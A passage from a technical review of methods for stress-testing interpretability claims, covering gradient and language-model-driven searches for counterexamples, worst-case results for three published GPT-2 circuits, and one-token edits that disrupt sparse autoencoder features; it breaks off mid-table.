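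Wu and Hilton estimate probabilities too small to measure by plain sampling. They compare importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and reweights them, with extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's logits and extends it beyond the observed values. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In both papers the rare event is that the model's top choice is a particular token, so someone testing a circuit would instead have to estimate the probability that disagreement exceeds the tolerance. These estimates are not upper bounds, and they will probably be too low if the search misses a whole family of failures.

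### Gradient-guided token search

Random sampling does not use the information in the model's internals about nearby inputs. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient of a score with respect to the input tokens to choose which edits to try. It comes from research on adversarial prompts, where the score measures how close the model is to producing a chosen output. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) summarises this original form, which starts from an arbitrary prompt of fixed length. To test an explanation, the tester starts from a prompt within the explanation's scope and uses the disagreement between the model and the explanation as the score.

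Let $L$ be the disagreement, $e_i$ the vector of the token now at position $i$, and $u_v$ the vector of some other token $v$. If $v$ replaces the current token, the change in disagreement is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot (u_v - e_i).$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying it by the table of token vectors gives an estimate for all 700,000 one-token edits of an IOI prompt. The search then proceeds as follows:

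1. Compute the disagreement and its gradient for the current prompt.
2. At each position that the scope allows to vary, shortlist the $m$ tokens with the largest estimated increase.
3. Build $B$ candidate prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
4. Discard candidates outside the scope, then run the model and the explanation on the rest to measure the actual disagreement.
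5. Keep the best candidate if it beats the current prompt, and repeat for $T$ rounds.

The exact scoring in step 4 is necessary because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. An edit with a high estimate may even lower the disagreement. The scope check is just as important, because without it an optimiser will return inputs the claim doesn't cover if they score higher. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts after which a model would predict "dog", they had to ban the word itself because the search otherwise often just repeated it. For the IOI circuit, a tester might let only the place and the object vary, because changing a name can change the right answer.

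In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to SAE features. They allowed one changed or added token per attack and shortlisted 300 tokens. Their largest setting evaluated 200 candidates exactly in each of 30 rounds, for a total of 6,000 evaluations per attack. They attacked each position separately, so a 15-token prompt needs 15 attacks, plus one for an added token, and up to 96,000 evaluations. They ran the attacks on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory and expect that more rounds or more memory would produce stronger ones, so the damage they report is a lower bound on what one token can do.

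### When the disagreement has no useful gradient

GCG needs a score that changes smoothly, and some natural measures don't. Li and colleagues wanted to know how far a small edit changes the set of active features. They measured this by the overlap between the $k$ most active features before and after the edit:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k},$$

where $I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ most active features in $z$. Suppose $k$ is 2 and features A, B and C have values of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.8. The top two are A and B. An edit that raises C to 3.9 leaves the overlap at 100%, and an edit that raises it to 4.1 reduces the overlap to 50%. The overlap is flat almost everywhere and jumps where two features change places, so its gradient is zero at nearly every input, and the search has no sign that the first edit was a step in the right direction.

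The search used two scores. To compute gradients, it replaced the overlap with a smooth surrogate, the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature values. It took these values before the step that sets most features to zero, because a feature that is already off stays at zero under small changes and so gives no gradient. To choose among the candidates, it used the real overlap. The surrogate therefore only has to suggest good edits, because it isn't used to decide which ones succeed.

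Turning a single feature on or off raises the same difficulty, because the outcome is yes or no. Here the search used the logarithm of the feature's share after a softmax over all features as the surrogate, and compared candidates by the feature's rank. This shows the difference between an edit that moves a feature from 10,000th place to 50th and one that has no effect, even if the feature is still off in both cases.

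KL divergence is smooth, so someone testing a circuit can usually use it for both purposes. The tester can hold the corrupted input fixed during one search and vary it in the next, or alternate between editing the two prompts.

### What a failed gradient search proves

GCG often gets stuck at a prompt that no single token swap improves, even when a different prompt would do much better, so its result depends on where it starts. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) extended GCG to find prompts that strongly activate a given neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. They ran the search on one neuron from 60 random starts, and the highest activation a run reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run that finds no counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and the tester should report the number of starts as well as the best result.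 Each run took about 200 seconds on one GPU, so all 60 would take a little over three hours.

The search has particular trouble with words made of several tokens. If a word consists of two tokens, changing either alone may produce nonsense, so the search never reaches the word it would get by changing both. One version of the search restarts every 30 rounds from a single surviving prompt, which helps it escape such dead ends. Another suggestion is to let the search insert and delete tokens.

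GCG also tends to produce gibberish, since nothing in the score favours ordinary language. Thompson and colleagues subtracted a penalty for unlikely text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, H(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $H(t)$ is the average surprise, or cross-entropy, of a language model at each token of the prompt $t$. The right value of $\lambda$ differs between neurons, so they ran eight values at once and kept the best prompt for each. They compared the results with the Pile, a large collection of text, where passages of 12 tokens have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treated prompts below 6 as reasonably ordinary.

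One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". A search found that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which a scan of ordinary text would be unlikely to turn up. But the search's advantage over scanning mostly disappeared when the prompts had to be fluent. In another experiment, the goal was to find text that pushed the residual stream in a randomly chosen direction. Unrestricted search beat a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, but the scan did slightly better when search results had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

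If the scope is ordinary text, a tester with a large corpus should scan it first. One scan can test thousands of features, while gradient search takes more compute with every feature tested. Gradient search is more useful for a few important features, or when the scope includes misspellings, odd combinations and other text that people rarely write.

### Projected gradient search in embedding space

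Another way around the difficulty of swapping tokens is to ignore the tokens and adjust their vectors directly. For GPT-2 small, each position then has 768 numbers that can change by any amount. Projected gradient search repeats the update

$$e \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(e + \eta\, \nabla_e L\right),$$

where $e$ holds the vectors of the whole prompt, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}$ moves the result back to the nearest point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original prompt. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, with no candidates to score, so a hundred steps cost far less than a GCG run.

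The method is a standard attack on image classifiers, but for a language model almost none of the points it visits correspond to text. A tester can replace each adjusted vector with the nearest real token, but Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work in which this step lost much of the activation gained by the optimisation. The problem is worse in a small neighbourhood, because if $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance from each token in the prompt to its closest neighbour in the vocabulary, the replacement always returns the original prompt.

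Whether a point found by gradient search counts as a counterexample depends on the scope of the claim. If the claim covers a small numerical neighbourhood, any point in it where the explanation and the network disagree by more than the claim allows is a counterexample, even if the point matches no real text. If the claim covers only text, the point suggests which positions and directions the explanation handles badly, but the tester still has to find real tokens with the same effect. A failed search proves little in either case, because gradient steps can stop at a local peak. Proving that the neighbourhood contains no counterexample requires a formal verifier.

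### A language model as attacker

Gradient methods are poorly suited to testing claims about meaning because they change tokens without regard to it. To test a feature label such as "legal text", a language model can instead write a recipe in the style of a contract, or explain a contract in everyday words. It can then revise these texts based on how strongly the feature activates.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this method on features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each feature, the procedure was:

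1. Give the attacker, in their case Gemini 3 Pro, the tokens that activate the feature most, several strongly activating passages, and the activation on each token of those passages.
2. Ask it for an explicit hypothesis about the pattern the feature detects.
3. Have it write five texts that contain this pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording.
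4. Run the target model on all ten and record the feature's highest activation in each.
5. Stop after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

The thresholds for success depended on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A text without reasoning had to exceed 50% of that maximum, and a paraphrase had to stay below 5%. Anything in between counted as a failed attempt, so borderline activations could not decide the result.

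The attack uses at most 100 candidate texts per feature and takes about two hours on one GPU for a batch of up to 20 features. It succeeded within two rounds for 75% of the 153 features with a reported number of rounds. The method requires no gradient through the explanation, and the texts it finds are readable, so a person can judge whether they fall within the scope.

That judgement is also the weak point of the method. The loop measures activations, but it doesn't measure whether a text contains no reasoning or whether a paraphrase keeps all of it. The same language model proposed the hypothesis, wrote the texts and gave the final verdict on the feature. A more careful test would use a separate judge, human or otherwise, who doesn't know the activations. The success rate also doesn't measure how often the label fails on ordinary text, because the attacker chose every input to make it fail.

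An unsuccessful attack shows only that this attacker, with this prompt and number of rounds, found nothing. The attacker may have started from a poor hypothesis, and a more capable model might do better on the same feature.

Simpler attacks can rule out the weakest labels first. Before using the language model, Ma and colleagues took text that contained no reasoning, inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, and checked whether the activation rose. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) selects existing sentences by similarity to find "close negatives", which resemble the sentences that activate a feature but do not activate it. A label that is too broad will wrongly cover these sentences, so they can falsify it. This method needs no attacker, but it can find only failures that the available text already contains.

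### How much the adversary may choose

An adversary can also search over what to ablate while keeping the input fixed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this for a method that divides a model's parameters into many small subcomponents. If the division is right, ablating any combination of the subcomponents that play no role on a given input should leave the output unchanged. The adversary looks for the combination that changes the output most.

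Without restrictions, this adversary succeeds too easily. Suppose 1,000 inactive subcomponents each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so the total is zero. An adversary that removes exactly the negative ones shifts the logit by 5, even though no single subcomponent matters. The paper argues that such a result reflects a coincidence on one input rather than a defect in the explanation. Its method therefore searches for combinations of ablations that change the output on many inputs, because the noise is unlikely to have the same pattern on all of them.

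In circuit testing, a single bad pair of prompt and corrupted input, however contrived, refutes a claim about every pair. But a corrupted input that makes the circuit disagree with the full model on hundreds of prompts is better evidence that something important lies outside the circuit. The tester can search for such an input directly by maximising the average disagreement over a batch of prompts instead of the disagreement on one prompt.

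### Choosing a method

The methods work well in sequence. A random sample gives a failure rate and a percentile bound, and its worst pairs make good starting points for gradient search. The percentile bound applies only to the random sample, because inputs selected by a search don't represent the distribution. It also helps to give random sampling as many model runs as the more elaborate search, since otherwise the search may find a larger maximum only because it had more runs.

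Before drawing conclusions from a search that finds no failures, the tester should check that the search can find a known failure. One way is to delete a head that the circuit needs on some prompts and run the same search on the damaged circuit. If the search misses the resulting failure, then finding none in the original circuit is very weak evidence that the circuit is correct.

| Method | Best suited to | Cost | What it shows if it finds nothing |
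|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | One-token edits of a few prompts | About 700,000 circuit runs per IOI prompt and corrupted input | The claim holds on that set |
| Random sampling | Failure rates and percentiles on a template | 1,049 independent draws to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence | Failures are rarer than about $3/n$ in the sampled distribution, with 95% confidence |
| Adaptive sampling | Rare failures of a kind the tester can guess | Similar per draw, plus the work of designing the sampler | A bound on the failure rate, if the tester reweights the draws |
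| Greedy coordinate gradient | Unusual text and small edits | Up to 6,000 evaluations per attack for Li and colleagues | Little, unless many different starts also fail |
| Projected gradient search | Images and numerical neighbourhoods | One forward and one backward pass per step | Little without a formal proof |
| Language model as attacker | Feature labels and other claims about meaning | Up to 100 texts per feature for Ma and colleagues | This attacker found no counterexample within its budget |

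## Worst-case results for three published language model circuits

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found large failures in the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits using only random sampling. For each task, they measured the KL divergence on all one million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted inputs.

This free pairing is harsher than the earlier tests used to find and check the circuits. In the original data, each prompt had its own corrupted input, which changed little beyond the information the task needs. IOI pairs shared a place and an object but differed in the names. Greater-than pairs shared the event and the century. Docstring pairs shared the function's name and, in the listed examples, three of its six arguments. Therefore, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran a second test on a million pairs matched in these ways.

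| Circuit | Free: mean | Free: 99th percentile | Free: maximum | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Under free pairing, the circuits fail on typical pairs as well as rare ones. The median divergence for IOI is 5.12, almost the same as the mean, and three-quarters of the pairs have a divergence above 4.01. A worst-case test adds little here, because most readers would reject the claim based on the mean alone.

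The mean is more misleading for matched pairs. If the model is nearly certain of a token, the IOI circuit's mean divergence of 0.59 corresponds to giving that token a probability of about 55%. Its maximum of 8.83 corresponds to about 1 in 7,000 and is 15.47 standard deviations above the mean. For the docstring circuit, the paper's table gives this distance as 9.19 standard deviations. The text gives it as 9.97, but that is the divergence itself.

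At a tolerance of 0.7, more than a quarter of the matched IOI pairs and about three-quarters of the matched docstring pairs are counterexamples. Greater-than has none in a million draws. At a tolerance of 5, the rate falls to a little over 1 in 10,000 for IOI and to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for docstring.

Within each kind of pairing, the three circuits rank in the same order by mean as by maximum. The order depends on the pairing, with IOI worst under free pairing and docstring worst under matched pairing.

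### Two failing IOI prompts

In one of the worst matched prompts, Alicia and Steven "had a lot of fun at the hospital", and then "Steven gave a kiss to". The corrupted input has the same wording, but Jacob and Jose are at the hospital and Amber gives the kiss. These are the most likely next tokens, with their logits:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Alicia (18.22) | her (15.33) | the (15.10) |
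| Circuit | Steven (20.09) | her (14.66) | the (14.60) |

The KL divergence is 6.62. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so the circuit gives "Steven" more than 200 times the probability of any other token. Repeating the giver's name is the mistake that the claimed mechanism should prevent. The logit difference also has the wrong sign, so this failure doesn't depend on the choice of KL divergence.

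The circuit makes the same mistake in all ten of the worst matched pairs that the paper lists. Three are less convincing because the corrupted input contains the giver's name, so components outside the circuit could have supplied it. The highest divergence in the list is 7.07, below the maximum of 8.83 in the summary table, so the list and the table probably come from different samples. The docstring maximum is also lower in the list (8.73) than in the table (9.97).

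The worst free pairs look different. The worst is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with a divergence of 14.64. The model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three are "them", "the" and "Daniel", in that order. The pair's corrupted input is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", which "them" completes naturally. The circuit's top prediction is "them" in eight of the ten worst free pairs.

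This is weaker evidence against the IOI account than the matched failures are, because the account explains how the model selects between two names, not how it comes to produce a name rather than a pronoun.

### Do romantic objects cause the failures?

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggested that some parts of the model outside the circuit are normally dormant and become active when a romantic object appears.

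The ten worst free pairs give this idea little support. Basketball and kiss each appear in four of them, and necklace appears in two. The four kiss pairs all use the same prompt, about Erica and Justin, with different corrupted inputs, while the basketball pairs use three different prompts. The corrupted input about Samuel, Adam and Daniel appears in five of the ten pairs.

The names in this list follow a clearer pattern than the objects. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a name typically given to women, while the giver's name and every name in the corrupted input are typically given to men. Perhaps a corrupted input about three men makes the circuit less likely to answer with a woman's name. This is a guess from only ten pairs, and it doesn't apply to the matched pairs, where the right answers include Stephen, Brandon and Patrick.

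The matched list fits the romantic explanation better, with four kisses, three necklaces, a ring and two basketballs. The test used only eight objects (the other four were a bone, a computer, a drink and a snack), so by chance about four of the ten prompts would have a romantic object, instead of eight. But Rachel is the giver in four of the ten prompts, so the prompts aren't independent, and the names may matter as much as the objects.

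uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also grouped the free pairs by object and place and compared the highest percentiles of each group. Kiss and necklace did especially badly, though so did some other objects and combinations. However, these percentiles can depend on very few prompts. Spreading 1,000 prompts over eight objects gives about 125 prompts, or 125,000 pairs, for each object. The 99.9th percentile for an object depends on its worst 125 pairs, and one bad prompt appears in 1,000 pairs. A single unlucky combination of names could therefore make a whole object look bad.

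A more direct test would keep the names and the place fixed, replace "kiss" with "drink", and measure how much the divergence changes. A consistent drop across many combinations of names would be good evidence that the circuit leaves something out.

### The docstring circuit and the argument `file`

Seven of the ten worst free pairs for docstring have the same corrupted input, a function with the arguments `key`, `file`, `filename`, `files`, `line` and `expected`. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction for the next argument is `file`, which appears in the corrupted input but in none of the original prompts. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to carry an argument's name to the output, a route that the account of the circuit doesn't include.

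uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failures to corrupted inputs that have `file` as an argument. Their evidence is narrower than that, because most of it comes from one input with three similar names. Another corrupted input in the list also has a `file` argument, and there the circuit still ranks the right answer, `port`, first. When they looked beyond the ten worst pairs, they couldn't find an explanation for the docstring failures that they could confirm statistically.

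In six of the ten worst matched pairs, the circuit makes a more ordinary mistake and repeats an argument that the docstring has already described. For example, one docstring has described `file` and `server`, and the next argument is `values`. The model predicts `values`, but the circuit repeats `server`, with a divergence of 7.64. It seems that without the rest of the model, the circuit can fail to track its position in the argument list.

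### Why greater-than did best

The greater-than task is part of the reason. After a start year such as 1520, dozens of end years are valid and the model spreads its probability over many of them, so a circuit can rearrange that probability without a large penalty. In IOI and docstring, the model often strongly favours one token, and a circuit that picks another incurs a large penalty. Matching also helps, because a matched corrupted input for greater-than changes only two digits, so the rest of the model still gets nearly the right context.

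The worst matched pair starts from "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15". The model's top choices are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid. The model's preference for round numbers seems to depend on something outside the circuit. But Hanna and colleagues only set out to explain how the model favours later years, so this is not a counterexample to their account.

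For this task, a tester could check every prompt instead of sampling. Hanna and colleagues drew their prompts from 120 nouns and 768 years, which gives about 92,000 combinations. Matching determines the corrupted input for each prompt, so running the circuit on every combination would take less than a tenth of the million runs in the sample.

Under free pairing, the greater-than circuit does worst on prompts with a late start year. Eight of the ten worst pairs involve a dispute that began in 1694, so the only valid end years are 95 to 99. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say this was predictable. The corrupted input always has a start year ending in 01, which allows every year from 02 to 99, so its ideal output differs most from the correct output when the prompt's start year is late.

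They illustrate this by assuming that the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years. On that assumption, even a circuit that ignored the prompt and answered as if it had read the corrupted input would have a divergence of only

$$\ln\frac{98}{5} \approx 2.98,$$

well short of the 5.31 they report. To reach 5.31, the circuit would have to give the five valid years about 0.5% of its probability in total, compared with 5% under the even spread.

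The assumption of an even spread is wrong, and correcting it could close this gap. Hanna and colleagues found that the model's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, so a start year of 01 should leave much less than 5% for the years from 95 to 99. The matched results are a bigger problem for the explanation, because matched corrupted inputs also end in 01, yet their largest divergence is 0.60, on a prompt that starts in 1520.

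### A conflict in the free-pairing figures

The worst free pair for greater-than combines the dispute of 1694 with a corrupted input about a voyage that began in 1601. Both years are in the same century, so this differs from a matched pair only in that the nouns are different. A divergence of 5.31 would mean that changing the noun raised the divergence to almost nine times the largest value in a million matched pairs. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed in the paper, where the model and the circuit both rank 95 first, with similar logits of 27.43 and 27.09.

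Some of the IOI and docstring entries have the same problem. In one of the pairs about Erica and Justin, both the model and the circuit rank "Erica" first, but the listed divergence is 13.35. The circuit's most likely token out of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so "Erica" can contribute at most $-\ln(1/50{,}000) \approx 10.8$. The rest would have to come from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which have little weight in the sum.

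uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso produced the listed outputs by running the worst pairs again, so the mistake could be in the outputs or in the divergences. Until someone repeats the free-pairing test, its exact figures deserve little weight. The matched lists show no such conflict, which is a reason to rely on them instead.

### Whether free pairing is fair

Even if the figures are correct, a defender of the circuits could object that free pairing tests a claim nobody made. Researchers found these circuits by holding the place, object or century constant, so the circuits didn't need to carry that information. Free pairing replaces it with information from an unrelated sentence and treats the resulting disruption as a failure of the circuit.

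uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the IOI account describes heads that detect duplicates, suppress names and copy names, and that none of these steps depends on the place or the object. They add that the tasks don't require the extra information that free pairing removes, and that all the inputs still follow the same narrow template.

Their reply works for a claim about which name the model prefers. If the object is irrelevant to that choice, the circuit should choose the right name whatever object the corrupted input contains. The reply works less well for KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary. The model may well assign different probabilities to "her", "the" and "them" in a sentence about a kiss than in one about a basketball, and a circuit for choosing between names need not reproduce those differences. A fairer version of the free-pairing test would therefore score only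 the logit difference between the two names.

### Average-case scores for the same circuits

In the original papers, the IOI and greater-than circuits looked about equally good, achieving 87% and 89% of the model's score. With matched pairs, however, the mean KL divergence is about seven times higher for IOI than for greater-than, and the maximum is about fifteen times higher. Comparing whole distributions one prompt at a time therefore reveals a large difference between the two circuits, even on average.

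Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reached a similar conclusion about IOI with a different method. They used mean ablation and computed the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered on each prompt. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Outliers that large can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they don't necessarily indicate a large error. The wide middle range is better evidence, and it led Miller and colleagues to conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. The docstring circuit's results also varied widely from prompt to prompt.

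Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied stricter average-case tests to the same three circuits, using a simplified version of the greater-than circuit. In their equivalence test, they counted how often the circuit scores higher than the model on the task, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent. All three circuits failed this test, which allowed a margin of ten percentage points either way.

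| Circuit | Original average score | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Largest matched divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 87% of the model's logit difference | 24% | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 89% of the model's probability difference | 7% | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 42% correct, compared with 56% for the model | 10% | 9.97 |

Greater-than has the worst result of the three circuits on the equivalence test but by far the best worst-case result. This is possible because the equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on nearly every prompt fails the test badly but has no large errors. The 7% would therefore mislead someone who wants to know whether a circuit ever goes seriously wrong.

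Shi and colleagues also tested whether the circuits contain everything the task needs and nothing more. They knocked out each circuit and checked whether the remaining network's score was statistically independent of the full model's score. The two scores were dependent for all three circuits, so some relevant information remained outside each one. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. The docstring results conflict, because the circuit passes the test for unnecessary connections in the main table, but in the appendix fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than randomly added ones.

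The circuits still capture much of what matters for their tasks, although this is a weaker claim than saying they agree with the model on every prompt. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The docstring circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 30%.

### IOI prompts with more repeated names

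Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts where its published algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives Mary a drink, so that both names occur twice. In a harder version, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary's name occurs three times. The published algorithm removes every duplicated name and outputs the one that remains, so it has no name to output for either version.

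Wang and colleagues had already used similar prompts to make GPT-2 small give wrong answers. Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit on them too, with 200 prompts of each type:

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

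The circuit does much better than the full model it is meant to explain, because of how the experimenters isolated it. Only John's name occurs twice in the original prompts, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, but none from a second "Mary". Mean ablation cuts the missing connections, so the circuit carries the signal that "John" is repeated but not the signal that "Mary" is. As a result, one of the heads that suppress names attends mainly to "John" in the circuit, which leads to the right answer, whereas in the full model it attends about equally to both repeated names.

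Adding ten of the missing connections, from the second "Mary", improved the circuit, bringing its logit difference to 77% of the model's. For the prompts with three mentions of Mary, adding twenty brought it to 78%. Nainani and colleagues looked for further heads that matter on the new prompts and found none, so the same 26 heads are enough.

They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That fairly describes the heads, which keep their roles on prompts that nobody used to find them. But it overstates how well the circuit generalises as originally specified, because the list of connections was incomplete and the three-step algorithm gives no answer where the model usually gives the right one. The result also fits the finding by Zhang, Geng and Zhang that IOI circuits rarely reproduce GPT-2's mistakes. A test that scores the circuit on correct answers would miss this problem,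 because the circuit often answers correctly when GPT-2 does not.

The order of the names also matters, even in the original prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit recovers more of the model's logit difference when the giver's name comes first, as in "John and Mary", than when the right answer comes first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. The circuits for GPT-2 small fell into distinct clusters that depended strongly on name order, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. The published IOI circuit may therefore blend two or more mechanisms. If so, no single account would fit every prompt closely.

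Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's results may also cover only one name order. The correct name comes first in the template they describe and in all 20 of the IOI prompts they list, and Miller and colleagues found the circuit less faithful on prompts with this order. Some of the difference between free and matched pairing could be due to wording, because each test may have used only one. All ten of the worst free prompts say that the two people "went to" a place, and all ten of the worst matched prompts say that they "had a lot of fun" there.

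### Later work

Later papers have cited the worst-case results more often than they have checked them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite them in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* as evidence that the IOI circuit can fail on harmless inputs, but their own experiments concern other tasks. They ran an automated circuit-finding method on a copying task in five language models, using common words in some runs and rare words in others, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure but mostly worked on each other's inputs.

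If a search method can return many different circuits for one task, one of them may fail on an input because the search happened to select the wrong connections, not because the account of the mechanism is mistaken. A tester can check by extracting several circuits and running the same input on all of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that most runs select, which would also remove some of the arbitrary ones.

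They also found that the evaluation method can hide failures. Some tests keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ablated individual connections, which is the stricter test.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested building worst-case scores into the search for circuits, so that the search rejects a circuit with large failures even if its mean is good. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and accepts a circuit only with a proof that its logits stay close to the model's throughout a small neighbourhood of each input. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs were about the same size but much less robust.

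## Small input changes that alter sparse autoencoder features

The result of a circuit test depends partly on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. Tests of SAE features avoid this problem because the tester only edits the text, runs the intact model, and compares the active features before and after the edit. If the features represent the concepts in a text, two texts with almost the same meaning should activate almost the same features. Li and colleagues (EACL 2026) searched for counterexamples.

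They define two kinds of failure. Let $d_c(c, c')$ be the distance between the meanings of two texts, and $d_z(z, z')$ the distance between their SAE features. Similar meanings can have different features,

$$d_c(c, c') < \epsilon_c \quad \text{and} \quad d_z(z, z') > \delta_z,$$

or different meanings can have similar features,

$$d_c(c, c') > \delta_c \quad \text{and} \quad d_z(z, z') < \epsilon_z.$$

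The constants $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ set what counts as similar and different. If texts with similar meanings can have different features, an inactive feature is poor evidence that a text lacks a concept. An active feature is also poor evidence that the concept is present if texts with different meanings can have similar features.

Because nobody can compute the distance in meaning between two texts directly, Li and colleagues used edit distance, the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and allowed a single edit. They reasoned that small edits usually change the meaning only slightly.

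### What one token can change

An attack can be untargeted, moving the features away from those of the original text in whatever direction works best, or targeted, moving them towards those of a particular unrelated text. The goal can be to change the whole set of strongest features or to switch a single feature on or off, and the edit can replace or append a token. Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations, using greedy coordinate gradient to choose the new token.

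The score for the whole set was again the overlap, which is the share of the strongest features that two texts have in common. Each text's list of strongest features had as many entries as there were active features in the unrelated text.

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. The texts, mostly between 5 and 30 tokens long, included news headlines, film reviews, sentences about art or science, and harmful and harmless requests. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the last token, where the model has to identify the topic.

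Changing one token cut the overlap with the original text's features from 100% to roughly 20–30%. In the targeted attacks, it nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The attacks could switch over 60% of the selected single features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. These headlines are among the paper's examples:

| Original | New token | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "UITableView" for "Depot" | Overlap with the original falls to 23.8% |
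| "Federated sales decline in August" | "defenses" for "sales" | Overlap with "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" rises from 27.1% to 61.3% |
| "Colgate to cut workforce" | "mycelium" for "to" | One feature falls from 4th place to 1,247th |
| "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" | "estate" for "bounce" | One feature rises from 9,715th place to 9th |

An overlap of 20–30% is about what unrelated texts had in these experiments. If anything, that comparison understates the attack's effect, because Li and colleagues left out pairs of unrelated texts whose overlap started at 30% or more (35% for the smaller Gemma model). Their results also average over attacks at every position in the text, so a score based on the most damaging position for each text would be at least as bad.

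Attacks that tried to switch on the features with the lowest activation on the original text consistently failed. Li and colleagues think this is because many of these features are dead, meaning no input activates them. If so, the failure is not evidence of robustness. The targeted attacks avoid this problem because they try to switch on features that the unrelated text is known to activate.

The attacks also worked in other layers. In later layers, the original features were easier to disrupt, but the features of a chosen text were harder to imitate. Edits found on one model also changed another model's features, though less strongly.

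### How much harmless edits change

These results mean little unless we know how much the features change under an ordinary edit. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one token replaced by a synonym. The average feature overlap with the original text was between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the selected single features switched on or off.

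They conclude that SAE features are not robust even to harmless edits. The single-feature result suggests a narrower conclusion, because the features they tried to switch off were the strongest in each text and stayed active. The roughly 30% of features that dropped out of the list were therefore probably among its weaker ones. Synonym changes are less of a problem for someone who relies on one strong feature than for someone who compares whole lists.

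Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a broader baseline, using 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs from eight models. They made six kinds of edit to prompts such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater" and read the features at the last token of a phrase that every version kept.

| Edit | Example | Active features switched off |
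|---|---|---|
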